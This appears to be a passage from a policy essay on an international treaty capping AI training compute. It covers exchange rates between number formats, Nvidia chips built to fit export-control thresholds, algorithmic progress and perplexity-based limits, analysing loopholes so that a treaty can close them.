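Suppose that before the revision A runs only 12 units of FP8 and 2 of FP16. It counts as 8 and has 2 units of allowance left, which the treaty lets it carry forward. After the revision there are at least three ways to value them:

- Left unconverted, as Kyoto left its units, they remain 2 and cover 2.5 units of FP8 instead of the 4 that A gave up.
- Converted by the rise in A's base-year total, they become 2.48 and cover 3.1.
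- Converted by the operations A says it gave up, they become 3.2 and cover all 4.

The last option depends on knowing which operations a state decided against, and nobody can check this because logs record only the operations it ran. State A would therefore always claim that it had given up FP8.

Converting by base-year totals fails for a different reason if states can trade. B's units convert at 1 and A's at 1.24, so B could sell its 2 spare units to A the day before the switch. A would convert them to 2.48, giving the two states 0.48 unearned units to share. Leaving units unconverted is the least bad of the three options, but letting them lapse is safer still. Training methods keep improving, so an operation that A saves this year will train a better model next year, and a treaty that allows carrying forward would in effect increase A's allowance. Carbon dioxide is different because a tonne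 that a country saves in 2012 and emits in 2013 does about the same harm in either year.

### Chips built to fit the rule

A chip's rating affects how engineers design the chip, with US export controls as a clear example, whereas the number governments assign to methane doesn't change its warming effect.

The October 2022 controls restricted chips based partly on their speed and partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then developed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the controls, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Nvidia designed these chips around the limit on data exchange, and that US officials believed they could offer nearly comparable capability for training AI models. A year after the first rule, BIS dropped that limit and instead restricted chips that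 exceeded either the old speed threshold or a new one for performance density, which relates a chip's speed to its size. It described the density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds". It also required exporters to give notice before shipping some chips just below the thresholds.

Nvidia also designed a chip, the H20, to comply with the new thresholds. IFP describes it as downgraded and calculates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful.

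Defenders of the climate comparison can reply that emitters adjust to a gas's rating, even though the gas itself doesn't change. HFC-23 credits gave factories a reason to produce more of the gas, and governments responded by excluding new plants from the scheme. The problem is familiar, but it develops faster with chips, as Nvidia showed by releasing compliant products within a year of the first rule.

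A treaty could also limit two different measures, as BIS did in 2023, which would leave designers less room than a single limit. The draft treaty's rule of taking the higher of two counts does something similar. In the example, it would make an FP8 operation count as 1, so neither state would gain any allowance by moving to shorter numbers. The rule leaves other loopholes. The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer who found a way to train with whole numbers would perform very few operations that count.

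### How far a weight can move

GWP revisions changed national totals by a few per cent, while the FP8 revision in the example changes A's totals by 24 and 48 per cent. The example isn't an extreme case, because the weights that TPP and the draft treaty's training limit give an FP4 operation differ by a factor of four.

GWPs are not inherently stable. Methane's value more than doubled between the IPCC's 1992 and 1994 reports, when the IPCC restored methane's indirect effects to the calculation, and choosing a 20-year horizon would triple the value governments use now. Later revisions stayed small because governments had settled what to count by 1997. A compute treaty could keep its revisions small in the same way, by deciding what the rate should measure (silicon, energy, speed or contribution to the model) before setting a number.

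Negotiators can also choose a starting rate that leaves less room for upward revision. If FP8 had counted as 1 from the start, A's base year would have come to 14, and no later discovery could have raised the rate much, because an FP8 operation is unlikely to do more than the same operation in FP16. The technical body might lower the rate, but states would then have more compute left under their limits than they expected, which is easier to announce than less. The drawback is that the treaty overcounts short formats, by a quarter if the true figure is 0.8.

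### Nobody to set the rate

Governments could freeze, revise or postpone GWPs because the IPCC supplied the values. No such body exists for number formats. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which an international group of experts reviews the evidence. It gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, taken from a 2024 study. The IPCC would have given a central value with an uncertainty range, calculated by a method that other scientists could repeat.

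Interested parties also hold the evidence, as Nvidia's part in the 4-bit studies showed. Developers know how their own large runs compare across formats, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that laboratories rarely share even simpler data on how well their models predict text.

The climate treaties never needed accurate values, which supports the analogy. The IPCC put the uncertainty of its GWPs at around 40 per cent, and Kyoto worked because every Party used the same number on both sides of its account. If the new compute rate of 0.8 had the same uncertainty, its range would run from 0.48 to 1.12, which includes the old rate of 0.5. Researchers who moved from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore not have shown that the old rate was wrong.

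That defence is weaker for A and B than for New Zealand, because a wrong rate cancels out only when the mix stays roughly the same. The treaty needs a rate that neither state can steer. Instead of naming a technical body to set it, the treaty could specify a test, for example by having a joint laboratory train the same model in both formats every year and publish the ratio. The runs would have to be long, and the states would have to agree on a standard model and training recipe.

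### A ceiling without a base year

A and B can restate their base year when the rate changes. The draft treaty limits every run by anybody to 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new rate would tighten or loosen that limit with nothing to offset the change.

The ceiling did come from somewhere, though. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, and give DeepSeek-V3 as an example, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI adds two more reference points, about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A treaty could therefore write the ceiling as a third of a named run and keep that run's log. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that all of V3's operations were in FP8 and that the treaty used plain FP16-equivalents:

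- At a rate of 0.5, V3 counts as 1.5 × 10²⁴ and the ceiling is 0.5 × 10²⁴.
- At a rate of 0.8, V3 counts as 2.4 × 10²⁴ and the ceiling is 0.8 × 10²⁴.

In both cases a developer may run 10²⁴ operations in FP8. A developer who trains in FP16 may run 60 per cent more operations after the revision. This is correct if FP16 operations are worth less relative to FP8 than people thought.

Negotiators could therefore fix the lack of a base year by adding one to the treaty. A harder problem is that nobody derived the 10²⁴ ceiling from a known level of danger. MIRI describes the number as its best guess, and says that choosing it is a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below the ceiling with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins.

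### Algorithmic progress

Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, points out that developers can improve a model by using more compute or by finding more efficient algorithms. A cap on operations limits only the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms would gradually weaken the link between any fixed threshold and the risk it stands for.

Estimates of the pace vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models in which the later one matches the earlier one with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because it found so few pairs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a much slower pace, with a total gain of 3,360 times over about a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times. It also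 finds that the gain may have been only 20 times for small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The table converts these into yearly rates and shows how long each would take to match the FP8 revision, which makes an FP8 operation count for 1.6 times as much. The rates from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assume steady growth over ten years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Months to match the FP8 revision | Gain over two years |
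|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | 1.35× | 19 | 1.8× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2× | 8 | 4× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in total | 2.3× | 7 | 5× |
| MIRI | 3× | 5 | 9× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6× | 3 | 36× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10× | 2 | 100× |

For any of the figures that apply to large runs, a few months of algorithmic progress matter more than the whole dispute between A and B. These figures are averages, and they make it look easier for the treaty to plan ahead than it is, because progress is uneven. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the move to the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models. An inspectorate might see little change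 for years and then a very large one.

The rate also depends on the scale at which one measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency has risen by about 3.3 times. But if the company runs the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. The gain is smaller because many improvements help only in large runs. Under a cap that stops runs from growing, the smaller figure applies, which modestly favours the cap.

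Developments in 2026 support the objection. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. At a threefold gain each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress.

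The best reply depends on what the cap is for. If A and B want to stay level with each other, algorithms known to both help them equally, so the format rate still decides who is ahead, and a 1.6-fold error in it matters a good deal. This argument weakens the more each side keeps its methods secret. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their data. If A's algorithms improve threefold in a year and B's twofold, A gains a 1.5-fold advantage in that year, nearly as large as the error in the rate.

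If the cap is meant to keep models below a dangerous level, the cap itself has to fall, and the format rate is a smaller problem. To cancel a threefold yearly gain, A's cap of 10 would drop to 3.3 after one year and 1.1 after two. The EU's national limits also fell every year, but only by a few per cent. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research on algorithms and keep a list of approved techniques for monitored runs. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain why a cap needs restrictions like these. Without them, companies would go on finding better algorithms that they couldn't fully use, and whoever broke the cap or stole the algorithms could catch up very quickly.

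A more radical reply is to measure the model instead of counting operations. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Any gain in pretraining would then count, whether it came from more chips, a shorter number format or a better algorithm. Developers would have to apply the measure quickly enough to keep up with progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when that logarithm is between 0.70 and 0.68. A developer would cross that band in eleven months at the earlier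 pace and in about seven weeks at the recent one.

Perplexity also needs an exchange rate. Companies cut text into pieces called tokens and usually score the model per token, but Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic cuts words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two equally good models have a log-perplexity of 0.91 per word, the one that uses 1.3 tokens per word scores 0.70 per token, and the one that uses 1.6 scores 0.57, which looks far past the limit. This conversion only requires counting tokens, so it would be easier to settle than the worth of an FP8 operation.

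Perplexity is also open to gaming. Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Radar Digital's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better loss. Kaplan warns that developers under a limit on pretraining alone could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.
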